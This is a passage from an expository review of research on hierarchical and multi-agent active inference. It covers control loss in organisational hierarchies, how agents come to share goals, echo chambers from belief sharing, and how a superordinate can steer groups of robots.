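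The model's weakness is that it assumes α without explaining it. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain it and found that the limit on size could disappear. *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey by Mookherjee (2009), sets out their argument. Employees work harder when a supervisor is more likely to check on them and dock their pay for time not worked, and supervisors are themselves checked by someone above them. Suppose an owner earns more by running a firm with one level of workers than by working alone. The same wage and the same chance of a check will then motivate every level of a taller firm equally well, so each new level adds to the profit and the firm can grow without limit.

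An exception arises when employees know exactly when someone is watching. They then work only at those times, so the owner's hours limit the size of the firm. Mookherjee reports that the main result also holds in several more realistic versions of the model.

Researchers disagree about whether the result holds. Camacho and White (1981) responded to Calvo and Wellisz in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) consider the result mathematically refuted, but Mookherjee treats it as sound. The steps in his outline do follow from the model's assumptions, so it is more useful to ask whether those assumptions fit a given organisation.

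The crucial assumption is that a supervisor's effort affects output only through the effort of the people below. Every level faces the same incentives regardless of what happens several levels up, so the losses don't multiply. In a later model by Yingyi Qian, output depends directly on the product of everyone's effort, and nobody can work all the time. Losses then multiply again and the firm has a maximum size, but Mookherjee points out that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter in this way.

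When agents hand a preference down a chain, each agent's output is the next agent's instruction, so the chain is closer to Williamson's case than to Calvo and Wellisz's. The comparison suggests why it matters to check each level against the original preference. If the cart's controller received the operator's target directly, with a precision of 4, it would aim for 8 metres instead of 5.71.

Checks depend on honest reports, though. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a supervisor can hide evidence about a worker but can't invent any. The worker then has a reason to bribe the supervisor to keep quiet, so the owner has to pay the supervisor extra to disclose it. Private information can do damage even without collusion. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) argue that employees can profit from knowing more than their superiors, that the owner's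 attempts to recover the money distort incentives, and that the resulting inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy.

### Do errors have to accumulate?

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller challenged Williamson's assumption that losses multiply. In the version that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, each level receives b times the message from the level above, plus a random error. Marris and Mueller suggest that good monitoring could bring b below one. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original.

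When b is below one, each receiver shrinks the message towards zero, as the agents in the cart example do when their own target is 0. If b is 0.8 and each level adds an error with a variance of 1, the total variance is about 2.05 after three levels, compared with 3 if b is one, and it never exceeds 2.8 however long the chain is. The original message also shrinks, to 51% of its size after three levels and about 1% after twenty. A long chain can therefore be very consistent because it barely responds to the top level.

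Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated control loss over time in a single link between a boss and a worker. The boss starts with perfect information, gives orders and asks for a report. Every message contains some random distortion. The boss bases her questions on what she already knows, so a poor report leads to a poor question and then to a worse report. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. Control also collapsed in the other two runs when they ran for longer.

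The authors conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but their model doesn't support a claim that strong. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's reports fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's requests, and no collapse occurred. Collapse appeared only after the authors added an exponent of 1.2, which made distortion grow faster as information got worse. They had reasons from psychology for the change, but the result depends on it. The simulation is a useful warning that a link which works well at first may stop doing so if the superordinate agent relies on the subordinate to tell it what to ask about.

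### Simulations with three or more levels

*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* applies Williamson's model to organisations with 3 to 11 levels. It compares several remedies, including mentoring, stronger ties between each superior and subordinate, and a second hierarchy alongside the first. It concludes that control needs to be uniformly high throughout the organisation when people's tasks depend on each other. This is partly because the fractions preserved at each link multiply. Three links that each preserve 0.8 of an intention preserve 0.512 of it together. Links of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 have the same average but preserve only 0.451, so a superordinate usually gains most by improving the weakest link.

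These simulations take the loss at each level as an input, so they can be used to compare remedies but not to estimate how large the loss is. No published simulation of active-inference agents seems to measure how well a preference is preserved across three or more levels. The maze and schema-based agents have two levels each, and Pezzulo's three-level scheme is a theoretical proposal.

Such a simulation would not be hard to design. Researchers could give every agent a known preference, send a target down the chain and record where the cart stops. They could then repeat the test with more levels and different rules for combining preferences. With the operator's target at 10 metres and the subordinates' at 0, the cart should stop, on average, at about 5.7 metres after three levels if the agents add preferences and pass on the total precision, 5.1 if they restate each result at the original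 precision, and 10 if they overwrite their own targets.

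## How agents at the same level come to share a goal

Agents can receive a goal from above, but they can also settle on one among themselves, as the ecosystems white paper expects them to. This matters for control from above because agents that receive an instruction may also watch and talk to each other. *As One and Many* (2025) places research on this kind of agreement at the "between-agent" scale, distinct from research on single agents or on groups that count as agents themselves.

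### Two agents and two buttons

In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulate two agents that have to press the same button, red or blue. They start at opposite ends of a small maze, with the buttons on either side of its centre. Each agent observes both agents' positions and can move one step at a time or wait.

The agents treat the joint goal as a hidden state that they have to infer. Each assigns a probability to "both red", "both blue" and the two mixed outcomes. If one agent sees the other heading towards red, it raises its probability for "both red", because it assumes that the other takes efficient routes. Both agents also find out at the end of each trial whether they succeeded. The designers give them a preference only for success, which means ending up at the same button, and don't specify which button that should be.

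In the first simulation, both agents began undecided between the red and blue buttons. Maisto and colleagues ran it 100 times and looked at the first 15 trials of each run. The divergence between the two agents' beliefs started low because they were equally unsure, rose as they formed different guesses, and fell quickly once they settled on a button. Chance determined which button they settled on, and from then on they almost always succeeded.

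To find out what produced the agreement, Maisto and colleagues removed the information that links an agent's position to its goal. The agents still learned after each trial whether they had succeeded, but they succeeded much less often and kept switching between buttons. They therefore needed to watch each other in this setup, although the researchers note that giving more weight to the feedback might have helped.

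An agent with weak beliefs tends to follow its partner, while two agents with strong and opposite beliefs pursue different goals and fail. In one run of 100 trials, the researchers occasionally made one agent certain that the goal was the other button, and the pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree on the new goal. This intervention is the closest thing in the simulation to an instruction from above, and it suggests that instructing one agent can be enough to redirect a pair. But the partner was easy to persuade, because the researchers didn't let either agent start an ordinary trial with more than 70% confidence in a goal. They set this limit so that the agents could still change their minds.

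### A leader that takes the long way round

In the second simulation, a leader knows which button is right and a follower doesn't. If the right button is red, the leader gets its preferred outcome only when both agents press red. The follower is satisfied with either button as long as both agents press the same one. The leader can't tell the follower which button is right, so it has to show the follower through its movements.

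The leader has two kinds of route. The short one takes three moves through the central corridor, where every square is equally far from both buttons, so the follower learns nothing from it until the last move. The long one takes five moves around the edge of the maze, on the red side.

Maisto and colleagues' model estimates an agent's goal from its distance to each button. If the squares are evenly spaced, the odds in favour of red at each position are the distance to blue divided by the distance to red. The table shows how confident a follower would be if it started undecided, stayed in the central corridor and treated each position as separate evidence. (The full model is more complicated, so these are not its simulated results.)

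| Leader's moves so far | Confidence in red, short route | Confidence in red, long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | Leader has reached red | 84% |
| 4 | | 94% |
| 5 | | Leader has reached red |

By making two extra moves, the leader gives the follower a good idea of the goal before arriving. Maisto and colleagues report that the leader uses such routes to help the follower, even though they take more moves. Similarly, in the experiments that inspired the model, people who knew the goal changed how they moved to make their intentions easier to read.

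The leader is sure which button it should press but not which one the follower will press. In its model, observations of the other agent are noisier when the agents' positions reveal little about the goal, so plans that pass through informative positions have less ambiguity and score better. The designers didn't give the leader a separate preference for being helpful, and without this position-dependent noise in its model, it might have less reason to take the long route.

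The simulation shows how a goal can pass between agents without a command, but it doesn't test obedience, because the follower has no preference for blue that it would have to give up. It would follow a mistaken leader just as readily. The leader can't learn to press blue, because it gives that instruction zero probability at the start and Bayesian updating can't raise a probability from zero. Two leaders with opposite instructions could therefore never come to agree by watching each other.

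### Anticipating the same future

Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, propose a more general account of shared goals. They start with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of the structure of conscious experience), who argued that the present moment always includes some of the past and the future. Someone listening to a melody hears the current note (the "primal impression") together with a lingering sense of the notes just before it ("retention") and an anticipation of the next one ("protention"). Protention is more immediate than deliberately imagining the future, and the listener may notice it only when they hear a wrong note.

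The paper then matches Husserl's concepts to the parts of an active-inference agent. Observations correspond to raw sensory data, and hidden states to what a person perceives from that data. The agent's knowledge of how the world works, A and B, corresponds to what Husserl called "sedimented" knowledge, which builds up from past experience. The preferences, C, resemble his idea that experience fulfils or frustrates what a person anticipated.

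Albarracin and colleagues associate the contents of protention with knowledge implicit in the model's parameters, and they distinguish protention from an explicit prediction. No single letter in the model stands for it. Agents share a protention when they have the same implicit anticipations.

Agents at the same level can come to share a goal without discussing it. People who take a shortcut across a park wear a path into the grass, and the path leads others to take the same route. Researchers call this influence "deontic value", which measures how far seeing a behaviour leads an agent to adopt it. A higher-level agent could use this influence by changing the agents' surroundings rather than the agents themselves, for example by painting a line to the dock.

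However, agents can share an anticipation without sharing a goal. Suppose two warehouse robots both anticipate that a parcel will end up at the dock. One prefers this outcome, while the other has merely learned that it usually happens. If the parcel gets stuck, the first robot will try to free it and the second will revise its forecast. A reviewer made this objection more generally, pointing out that people have protentions whether or not they have goals. The authors agreed, and replied that they should have described shared protentions as a necessary condition for shared intentions.

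### Predicting what companions will do

The mathematical part of the paper begins by describing what each agent can do and perceive. It uses a polynomial in which each term is a configuration the agent can adopt and the exponent gives the inputs it can then receive. (Strictly speaking, the exponents are sets, but it is enough here to count their members.) Suppose each warehouse robot has a camera with a shutter. When the shutter is open, the robot can see that the corridor is clear or that it is blocked. When the shutter is closed, the robot gets only a blank. Its interface is:

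p = y² + y

The first term is the open shutter, with two possible readings, and the second is the closed shutter, with one. The usual description of a Markov blanket has the same set of possible readings for every action, whereas here the readings can depend on what the agent is doing. For two robots side by side, the interface is:

p ⊗ p = y⁴ + 2y² + y

The two shutters have four joint configurations. With both open, there are four combinations of readings. With only one open, which can happen in two ways, there are two readings, and with both closed there is only one.

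Each robot then has a probability distribution over what all the robots will do and how the world will respond. Albarracin and colleagues show that every member of the group can have a model of this form, and that the construction can be repeated, so that an agent can model its companions' models of it, and so on to any depth. They present this as a starting point for a formal "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others believe and intend.

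Doing this in full would take a lot of computation, because a rule for how the world responds has to specify a reading for every joint configuration. One robot with a shutter has two possible rules and two configurations, which makes four combinations. Two robots have 16 rules and four configurations, which makes 64 combinations, and three robots have 32,768. Many of the rules are absurd, such as those in which one robot sees a corridor as clear while another sees the same corridor as blocked. A practical agent could leave these out, but it would still have to simplify a great deal in a large group. In the button task, each agent predicts the other's plan but doesn't model how the other models it.

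### Fitting local models together

Agents can predict each other without agreeing. To describe agreement, Albarracin and colleagues use a mathematical structure called a sheaf, which assigns data to overlapping regions. If the data match wherever the regions overlap, they fit together into exactly one description of the whole. Mathematicians call this "gluing".

Two robots might have areas that overlap at a junction. For each place in its area, each robot assigns a probability that the next parcel to pass through will go to the dock.

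| Place | Robot 1 | Robot 2, if they agree | Robot 2, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | 0.8 | Outside its area | Outside its area |
| Junction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Shelf | Outside its area | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first case, the two maps glue into one map of all three places, which each robot could use to anticipate what happens beyond its own area. In the second case, no single map fits both robots, and the mathematics locates their disagreement at the junction. Albarracin and colleagues write that agents whose models can be glued inhabit a "shared universe" and also share protentions if their models are suitable.

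They also point to existing methods for bringing such models closer together. In the simplest version, each robot would keep moving its estimate towards the other's until both assigned the junction a probability of 0.75.

This creates two problems for a superordinate. First, gluing requires only that the agents' models be consistent with each other, so two robots with the same wrong map meet this requirement. Second, if the scheduler had set robot 1's estimate to 0.9 so that parcels would go to the dock, the compromise would have weakened that instruction, even though neither robot rejected it.

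### How much the theory supports

The protentions paper has no simulation or data, and Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet provide a testable model. They leave the process of building a consensus to future work. The paper also doesn't include a superordinate that chooses the goal, so it describes what agreement would look like but not how anyone could steer it.

In the published reviews of *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, one reviewer called the paper interesting but wrote that it had "no empirical investigation or evidence whatsoever", and the authors largely agreed. Another thought that hierarchical active inference could already model groups without the new mathematics. The authors disagreed, arguing that the standard framework focuses on one agent and its environment and can't express how the world looks from each agent's perspective.

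The button simulations count partly against this reply, because they show two agents reaching agreement within the standard framework. But those agents share one small maze and have nearly identical models, so the new mathematics might still be useful for agents whose models only partly overlap.

A third reviewer questioned what the mathematics added, but wrote that it was hard to say much beyond "accept" because the journal issue was a tribute to Friston, one of the paper's authors. Passing peer review is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claims.

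### Three lookouts

Agents can reach agreement more directly by telling each other what they believe. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulate three lookouts that sit back to back and watch for a visitor that may be a friend or a predator. Each can see only about a third of the horizon, and none can tell friend from predator unless the visitor is close. They constantly broadcast their beliefs about where the visitor is, how close it is and whether it is friendly. Each broadcast contains a whole probability distribution, so the others learn how confident the sender is as well as what it believes.

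In one simulation, the visitor walks around the group for eight time steps. The first lookout sees it immediately and predicts where it will go next. The third doesn't see it until the fifth step, but communication lets it work out the location well before then. Without communication, it remains uncertain until it sees the visitor. Communication reduces the lookouts' free energy in nearly every comparison. The exception is the first lookout, which does slightly worse at the third step, apparently because the others distract it.

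The lookouts share information but have no goal to agree on, because they move their eyes only to learn more about the visitor. But agents that infer their joint goal as a hidden state, as in the button task, could share beliefs about that goal in the same way.

Agents can also develop a shared language without a designer. In another simulation, three agents began with random associations between words and what they stood for. After 512 episodes, they had a common code for locations, although two locations had the same word. The code differed from the one the lookouts had used earlier, so an agent from one group would not have understood the other. Friston and colleagues see a possible advantage for privacy, since outsiders can't decipher such a code. But a superordinate may also be an outsider, and to check what its subordinates tell each other, it would then have to learn their code or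 require them to use one it knows.

### When agreement is not evidence

Sharing beliefs is riskier than sharing observations because an agent's belief combines its latest evidence with its earlier beliefs, including those it formed from what other agents told it. An agent that treats another agent's belief as new evidence may therefore count the same observation more than once.

Suppose two robots receive the same reading from a corridor camera, and it favours "clear" by 4 to 1. Each is then 80% confident that the corridor is clear. If they exchange odds and each multiplies its own by the other's, both arrive at 16 to 1, or 94%. If they repeat the exchange, they reach 256 to 1, or 99.6%. They still have only one reading, so both should have stayed at 80%. If they had made independent observations, 94% would have been correct, but the increase from the second exchange would still be an error.

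Friston and colleagues guard against this by making the lookouts unable to hear themselves, so an agent can't directly count its own broadcast as evidence. But a belief can still come back through another agent. If robot 1 convinces robot 2 that the corridor is clear, then what robot 2 says next partly repeats robot 1's opinion. This repetition is possible in principle because the paper's equations have the agents take on each other's prior beliefs as well as their evidence. The simulations don't measure how much of it occurs.

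One solution is for each robot to leave out of its message whatever it learned from the receiver. This works for two robots but can fail when three or more form a loop. Robot 1 may pass evidence to robot 2, which passes it to robot 3, which passes it back to robot 1. Robot 1's own evidence then seems to be independent confirmation from robot 3, unless each piece of evidence is labeled with the original observation it came from.

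The robots could also average their log odds instead of adding them. Two robots at 80% would then stay at 80% however often they talked. But they would also stay at 80% if they had made independent observations, when they should have reached 94%. No fixed rule can be right in both cases, so the agents need to know where each other's beliefs came from.

In Friston and colleagues' design, more confident agents have more influence on the others. This makes sense when their confidence is justified, but unjustified confidence causes further problems. Suppose two robots have independent evidence that the corridor is blocked, each with odds of 4 to 1, while a third has a faulty sensor and is 99% sure the corridor is clear. Multiplying the odds makes the group 86% confident that it is clear. A robot that became overconfident by counting evidence twice would also have too much influence.

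The result can be an echo chamber, a group whose members become more certain by listening to each other instead of learning anything new. Friston and colleagues note the danger that a group can also amplify noisy or irrelevant information, particularly when its members can only infer each other's beliefs from ambiguous behaviour. They cite several earlier works on this, including *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (2022), by Albarracin and three others. They also suggest that a group can get stuck in a poor state even when each member's beliefs are the best it can form on its own. They leave open how individuals should update their models to improve the result for the group.

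### What peers do to an instruction

These effects can change an instruction even if every agent received it correctly. Suppose the scheduler's goal is to send 80% of parcels to the dock, and it tells two robots this. If each robot treats the other's 80% as further evidence of the scheduler's goal, their preference for the dock will rise to 94% and then 99.6%, just as their confidence in the camera reading did. If they choose destinations in those proportions, almost no parcels will go to the shelf. The divergence from the scheduler's intention is then 0.20 nats, but it would have been zero if the robots had not communicated. This amplification can happen without a chain of command, since both robots are only one level below the scheduler.

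It also makes the instruction harder to withdraw. Suppose the scheduler sends a new instruction that favours the shelf by 4 to 1, and the robots combine it with their existing preferences. A robot that had favoured the dock by 4 to 1 would become undecided. One that had reached 256 to 1 would still favour the dock by 64 to 1, a 98.5% preference. Limiting confidence, as Maisto and colleagues did between trials, would prevent this. With its preference for the dock capped at their limit of 70%, a robot would shift to a 63% preference for the shelf.

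If only some of the agents receive the instruction, the others are more likely to dilute it. Suppose the scheduler tells one robot in a group of five to prefer the dock at 0.9, while the other four are indifferent at 0.5. If all five then adopt the group's average of 0.58, they fall below the 2/3 that the warehouse robot needs before it will ignore its side corridor, so even the robot that received the instruction would check the corridor.

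The scheduler could instead tell that robot to keep its preference fixed, like the leader in the button task. If the other four keep averaging over the whole group, they will reach about 0.70 after three rounds and gradually approach 0.9. One robot with a fixed preference can therefore bring the others to the same preference without the scheduler contacting them. But anyone else who can fix a robot's preference has the same power. If another manager told a second robot to stay at 0.1, the remaining three would stay at 0.5 instead of moving toward either value.

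## Whether the group pursues what its members were told to prefer

A group of robots may not behave as the scheduler intended, even if each robot has the intended preference and nothing they learn from each other changes it. For example, if five robots decide by majority vote where the next batch of parcels goes, and each independently votes for the dock with a probability of 0.8, the batch goes to the dock 94% of the time. This exceeds the scheduler's target of 80% because the majority vote amplifies the robots' shared preference.

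### Treating a group as one agent

Active inference can describe a group as an agent if the group has its own Markov blanket of sensory members, which pass information in, and active members, which affect what is outside. Internal members deal only with the rest of the group. On this view, the group also has a generative model, which includes preferences. Designers usually write only the members' models, so researchers have to estimate the group's model from its behavior.

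*As One and Many* uses a method from psychology, where researchers fit models to the choices of human subjects. The modeller records what the group observed and did, chooses a type of model that could have produced this behaviour, and looks for the parameter values that best explain the recorded actions. The method needs a clear blanket, a suitable type of model, and parameters that visibly affect behaviour.

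The parameter is action precision, α, the power to which the agent raises the probabilities of its actions before choosing an action. At α = 0 it acts at random, and at high values it always takes the action it rates best. In a test with known values, the method recovered α well between 0 and 1. It could not reliably distinguish higher values, because the agent's behaviour hardly differed between them.

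### How the members' choices are combined

The simulated group played a slot machine with three arms. One arm gave the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the internal members already knew this. A sensory member passed each outcome on unchanged, the internal members voted for an arm, and an active member turned their votes into a single choice. There were 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members.

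| Set-up | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members, with an arm drawn at random in proportion to the votes | The same as each member's |
| Members with different precisions | Rose with the members' average, but less than proportionally |
| The arm with the most votes always wins | Rose much more steeply, especially in large groups |
| Members with different preferences | Much lower |

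In the first result, the group faithfully adopts its members' preferences. This is the least surprising result, because choosing an arm with probability proportional to its votes is the same as picking one member at random and choosing the arm it voted for.

Majority voting removes much of the randomness in individual choices. For five robots that each vote for the dock with probability 0.8, it has almost the same effect as doubling the precision of one robot's preference. The scheduler could compensate by setting each robot's probability to about 0.67, which would send 80% of batches to the dock. With 101 robots, it would have to set the probability to about 0.54, and a setting of 0.6 would already send 98% of batches there. Changing the voting rule is therefore safer in a large group than adjusting the robots' preferences.

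A superordinate may learn little by watching a group with mixed preferences from outside. If half the robots always vote for the dock and half always vote for the shelf, drawing in proportion to the votes gives a group that chooses at random. An observer might conclude that the robots don't care where the parcels go, even though each one has a firm preference. *As One and Many* notes that a flat preference and a very low precision also produce the same random behaviour. The superordinate would need to know which explanation is right, because raising the robots' precision could help if they only weakly favoured the dock but would do nothing if they were firmly split.

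### What the members expect of each other

The voting robots can choose without considering what the others will do, but in many tasks the value of an action depends on the actions of others. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) study this in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* by having active-inference agents play games repeatedly. Each agent's preferences are a probability distribution over combinations of all the agents' actions, with more probability on combinations that give it a higher payoff. Each agent estimates separately how likely each of the others is to cooperate, but doesn't know their payoffs.

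Each agent favours actions with a low expected free energy for itself, but the total for the group may not fall. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate this total, the ensemble expected free energy, by averaging each agent's expected free energy over the actions it might take, then adding up the averages. In the game of Chicken, an agent does best if it holds out while the others give way. In groups of three, one agent ended up holding out and two gave way, and the total rose because two of the three had taken the worse option.

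The Stag Hunt is a harder case for a superordinate because the agents agree on the best outcome. Hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or defect and hunt smaller prey alone. Each cooperator gets 4 if the stag hunt succeeds and 1 if too few others join. A defector gets 3 if everyone else cooperates and 2 otherwise. A superordinate that wanted everyone to hunt the stag would seem to have set the right preferences.

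Whether an agent cooperates then depends on how much it trusts the others. Suppose all three hunters are needed, and an agent thinks that each of the other two will cooperate with probability q. Ignoring information gain, its expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: 4q² + 1(1 − q²)

Defect: 3q² + 2(1 − q²)

Cooperating has a higher payoff only if q² is greater than 1/2, so q has to be above 0.71. The table gives this threshold and the simulation results for each version of the game. The agents played 500 rounds of Chicken followed by 500 rounds of the Stag Hunt, with 50 trials of each version.

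| Version | Trust needed (q) | Where the trials ended |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, any two can catch the stag | 0.19 | All in cooperation |
| Two agents, both needed | 0.50 | Mostly in cooperation |
| Three agents, all needed, and defecting never pays more than 2 | 0.58 | Mostly in defection |
| Three agents, all needed | 0.71 | All in defection |

The thresholds are a simplification, but they put the four versions in the same order as the results. The agents' history also matters, because they came to the Stag Hunt from Chicken, in which one of the three had been defecting. If the hunt requires all three, the two cooperators have good reason to expect it to fail, and so to defect as well.

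Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tried two ways of improving the outcome when all three agents were needed. Lowering the reward for defecting, which they treat as a penalty, helped in some trials. It worked better to have the agents first play the version in which two hunters were enough. The agents gained experience of cooperating and tended to continue when the rules changed to require all three. Their final preferences were the same as in the version where every trial had failed, but they now expected more cooperation from each other.

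A superordinate with the same problem would therefore need to influence what its subordinates believe about each other. It could start them on an easier joint task, or tell each robot that the others will cooperate. If the robots believed the message strongly enough to act on it, they would cooperate, which would make the message true.

### Private goals and common results

The hunters differed in what they expected but agreed on the best outcome. Agents can also have private goals that compete with a common one. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulates two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent has a private target and one it shares with its partner, and it wants both equally. It works out its position from a simple chemical sensor, which is very good in one agent and very poor in the other.

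The researchers varied two abilities. With perspective-taking, the weak agent could use its partner's movements to work out its own position. With goal alignment, both agents dropped their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times and scored the group by how closely the agents' final positions matched a bell curve around the shared target.

| Abilities | Weak agent | Group |
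|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow to find a target | Shared and private targets about equally common |
| Perspective-taking only | Faster | No clear improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with perspective-taking only | Better |
| Both | Clear improvement | Best |

Perspective-taking made the weak agent more capable, but without goal alignment the agent often used that capability to reach its private target. A higher-level agent that adds a common goal to its subordinates' existing goals may therefore also need to weaken those goals. The experiment is only modest evidence for this. Its score counts only the shared target, so removing the alternatives was almost bound to improve the score.

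Comparing the two conditions in which the agents had dropped their private targets is more informative. The preferences were the same in both, but the group did better when the weak agent could learn from the strong one. The researchers set the weak agent to give its partner's behaviour moderate weight, and the strong agent to ignore its partner, whose mostly random movements would have misled it. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that agents that rely too much on a partner can end up following one that knows no more than they do. Identical settings for every member may therefore be a poor choice even when they all share the same goal.

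"An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence" presents its results as collective intelligence that emerges from below, without incentives or instructions from above. But the researchers chose the degree of goal alignment and assumed that the agents knew which target was shared. In this respect, the simulation is closer to a higher-level agent imposing a common goal than to agents discovering one.

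In some groups, nobody sets a common goal. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (Mancinelli, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026) simulates competing firms that sell the same product. The price falls as total production rises, and each firm tries to increase its own earnings. In the two-firm version, the price is 30 minus the total number of units, and a unit costs the first firm 16 to make and the second 17.

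Standard economic theory predicts that the firms will make 5 and 4 units, which sets the price at 21 and earns them profits of 25 and 16, or 41 in total. If the cheaper firm made 7 units and the other none, the price would be 23 and total profit would be 49. Until demand fell, the firms in the simulation behaved much as the theory predicts. The first alternated between 5 and 6 units, and the second soon settled on 4.

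Suppose one company owns both firms and tells each to earn as much as it can. Both follow the instruction, and the owner earns 8 less than it could have. To get the higher total, it would have to make each firm's preferences depend on their joint earnings, or assign the production to the cheaper firm. But a regulator that wants low prices might be happy with the original arrangement. Whether the members' preferences produce the right group behaviour depends on what the superordinate wants from the group.

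One member can also disrupt another even if neither's preferences change. Mancinelli and colleagues made the second firm too confident about what its sales implied about its stock. That firm then failed to respond properly to a sudden boom, and the first firm's production became erratic, although its own model was correct. When demand was steadier, the first firm coped with an even more overconfident rival. With three firms, the other two were largely unaffected by such a rival, even when demand was less steady.

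The researchers conclude that each agent has less influence in a larger group. If so, a large group is harder for a faulty member to disrupt, but also harder for a superordinate to steer by adjusting one member. The evidence is limited because the paper presents individual 25-step simulations, and the two-firm and three-firm versions also differ in costs and demand.

### A response that no member prefers

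A group can respond to something its members have no preferences about. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulate 100 identical "birds" on a grid. Each bird observes its eight neighbours and flies in one of four directions. It prefers its neighbours to keep flying as they were, and has no preference for being in a flock. Over time, the birds still line up and form a flock.

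Birds flock by matching their neighbours' direction, avoiding collisions and staying close, and these rules are mostly in A. If a superordinate wanted a looser flock, it might achieve little by changing only C, and might do better to change how strongly the birds respond to each other.

To see how the flock reacts to a threat, the researchers made a predator appear briefly at a random place at step 5 and again at step 35. Birds that noticed the predator turned in random directions, and their alarm spread to their neighbours. In 468 simulations, the birds' alignment broke down faster the second time, when a large flock had formed, although the alarm spread in the same way. The researchers suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock. Alignment may also have fallen faster because it was higher to begin with.

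They also tested whether the birds' directions carried synergistic information about the predator's location, which is information available only from several birds together. For example, suppose two warning lights are each on or off at random, and a parcel is at the left dock if the lights match and at the right dock if they don't. Either light alone gives no information about where the parcel is, but the two together show which dock it is at.

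Maisto and colleagues measured how much information the directions of birds carried about which quarter of the grid the predator had appeared in, using all 4,950 pairs of birds in 1,000 simulations. A single bird's direction carried no detectable information. After the first attack, only pairs of immediate neighbours carried synergistic information. After the second, pairs five cells apart did too, but pairs seven cells apart did not.

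Someone who checked the birds' directions one at a time could therefore miss what the flock as a whole reveals. A superordinate may similarly need to look at a group's members together to know how the group is responding. But the result doesn't establish that the flock knows where the predator is in the way an individual could, because the analysis used only the birds' directions and some birds had sensed the predator directly. The simulation also doesn't show the flock using the information, since the birds fled in random directions and not away from the predator.

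### Is the group-level model only a description?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the group is an agent with preferences. Researchers can find a best-fitting model for almost any sequence of choices, and they decide which type of model to fit. In Kaufmann's simulation, they also decided what the group "expects", which is that agents will be near the shared target. That group has no active states, so it can't act on its surroundings.

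A similar objection applies to the flock's boundary. The researchers link birds that have flown in the same direction, find the main division in the network, and typically label the 10% to 20% of birds closest to that division as the Markov blanket. This rule will pick out some birds in almost any network, so finding a blanket this way is not strong evidence that the flock is a separate agent.

The best reply is that researchers also infer a person's preferences from behaviour, without needing to find a list of them in the brain. Maisto and colleagues start from the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result in cybernetics according to which an effective controller must embody a model of the system it controls. In their terms, the flock may *be* a model without *having* one, and they argue that this model is spread across the birds and the connections between them.

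This reply shows that a group's model doesn't have to be stored in one place, but not that any particular estimate of it is right. A better test would be whether the estimate predicts what the group does in new circumstances. For example, researchers could fit a model to a voting group, change the odds on the slot machine, and compare its predictions with those of a model that simulates every member. The experiments in *As One and Many* don't include such a test, but they show that an estimate can depend on the voting rule, so it may become wrong if the rule changes while the members stay the same.

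A superordinate can use a good description to monitor a group whether or not the group is really an agent, but controlling the group is harder. The scheduler can rewrite a single robot's C, but the voting group's preference depends on its members and how their votes are counted. The scheduler can change that preference only by changing the members, the information they receive, their roles or the connections between them. There is no general method for working out which of these changes would give a group the intended preference, which is one reason the researcher Jan Kulveit has called for a theory of hierarchical agency.

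## Human institutions as the highest level

A scheduler can set a robot's preferences, and a site agent can set the scheduler's, but some level has to be the highest. In proposals for large networks of agents, that level is generally people and their institutions, such as governments, companies and professions. Institutions pass laws, put up signs and teach norms such as how to behave in a courtroom. These laws, signs and norms have to become priors in an agent's model before they can guide its behavior.

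Institutions are only one source of a person's preferences. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explains that the basic theory gives an agent no drive to do what evolution favours. The usual solution is to add "fixed priors", expectations that experience can't revise. For example, evolution fixed the expectation of a normal body temperature, so a person who is getting cold can't simply come to expect being cold. But DNA can't hold enough information to specify a career. Kulveit guesses that people learn their more complex goals from experience and culture. Someone who usually wears a sweater when it is 10 °C outside comes to expect to be wearing one, so they pick it up on the way out.

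An artificial agent has no evolved priors unless its designers imitate them. An institution that controlled the designers could therefore have more influence over the agent's preferences than it has over any citizen's.

### How a sign can change a plan

Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, propose a way for institutions to influence agents through their surroundings. A "deontic cue" is a sign of an obligatory social rule, such as a red traffic light. The deontic value of a plan comes directly from such cues and reflects what a typical member of the community would do. The agent combines it with expected free energy, G. Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, write the rule as:

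P(π | o) ∝ exp( −G(π) + ln P(o | π) )

Here o is the cue, and P(o | π) measures how well the cue fits the hypothesis that π is the expected plan.

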